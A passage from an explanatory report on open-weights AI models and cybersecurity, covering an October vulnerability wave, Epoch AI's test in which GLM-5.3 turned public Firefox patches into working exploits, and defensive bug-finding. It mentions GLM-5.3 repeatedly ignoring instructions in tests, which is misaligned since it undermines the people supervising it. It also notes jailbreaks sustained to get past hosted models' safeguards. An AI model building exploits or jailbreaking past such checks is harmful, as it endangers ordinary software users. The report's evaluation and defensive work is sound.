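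Later that month, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, including ones called PHP2Shell and GitLab, and reported hacks increased. People began calling the month "Black October". The *Wall Street Journal* reported that specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, though Lambert gives this less weight because that industry has always had large thefts.

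On 30 October Lambert partly revised the earlier view. Lambert still largely stands by the forecast but is "nervous about it", and gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability but not disaster. Lambert now expects an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains software, and "fine" no longer seems the right word for that. By then the damage had mostly affected organisations that run large digital products, and public infrastructure had not gone down.

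Neither the quiet September nor the busy October is good evidence about open weights. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and victims often discover a break-in months later, so five quiet weeks prove little. A disclosure means that somebody, often a defender, has found a flaw. Some of the wave probably came from companies using AI to search their own code, as Glasswing's members had been doing since April. Lambert thinks much of the strain on responders shows the system working as it should.

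To blame a particular attack on open weights, investigators would have to show that the attackers used an open model and could not have managed with a hosted model or ordinary tools. They can't show this from the timing, because hosted models were improving over the same months, or from hosts' records, because nobody logs what happens on a private copy. So GLM-5.3 could have contributed a lot to October's events or almost nothing.

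### Epoch AI's test on Firefox

Experiments can at least show what an attacker could do with an open model. In late October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described such a test by Epoch AI on Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users.

The test concerned the "patch gap", the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adds fixes to its public source code before it ships them in a new version. It describes them as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to the flaws. An attacker who recognises a security fix can work out the flaw it corrects and attack people who still have the old version.

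Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. After one instruction, the model worked without help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page. This worked against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, and cost about $1,000 per version.

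*GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after Epoch AI spent about $100,000. Mozilla closed the hole in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

Lambert points out that an exploit is only one step in a crime. The attacker also has to get people to visit the page and then profit from what the exploit steals. But the exploit used to be the step that required the scarcest skill, and an ordinary criminal can afford $1,000.

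Hosted models have the same ability. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built eight working exploits from them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic's generally available models could build some exploits too when the company switched off their safeguards. These results aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted successes per patch, while Epoch AI tried to attack whole versions of the browser.

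Open weights therefore made this ability available to people whom nobody has vetted, but did not create it. To repeat Epoch AI's attack with Fable 5, a criminal would need a jailbreak that kept working through at least half a day of suspicious requests, from an account that Anthropic could close at any time. With GLM-5.3, the criminal needs only a rented server. On the evidence so far, we can attribute only this difference in access to open weights, and nobody knows how many attackers have taken advantage of it.

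### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders can download GLM-5.3 too. Z.ai reported using it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan other people's code. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests the model could help companies that want a cheaper way to check their systems.

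Hosted models can also do this work, and Glasswing's total of 10,000 vulnerabilities is much larger than Z.ai's. But Glasswing was for organisations Anthropic had chosen. A small software project not on the list could not use Mythos Preview, and a guarded model such as Fable 5 may refuse a tester who sounds like an attacker. An open model has neither problem, and it lets a company keep its source code on its own machines. The company does have to supervise the model carefully, because Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some tests.

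The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

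The Firefox test gives some support to both of them. Epoch AI could run it without anyone's permission, and the test made Mozilla's users safer. But GLM-5.3 built each attack in at most two days, and fixes took longer than that to reach users. Mozilla can shorten the delay by shipping fixes sooner after it publishes them.
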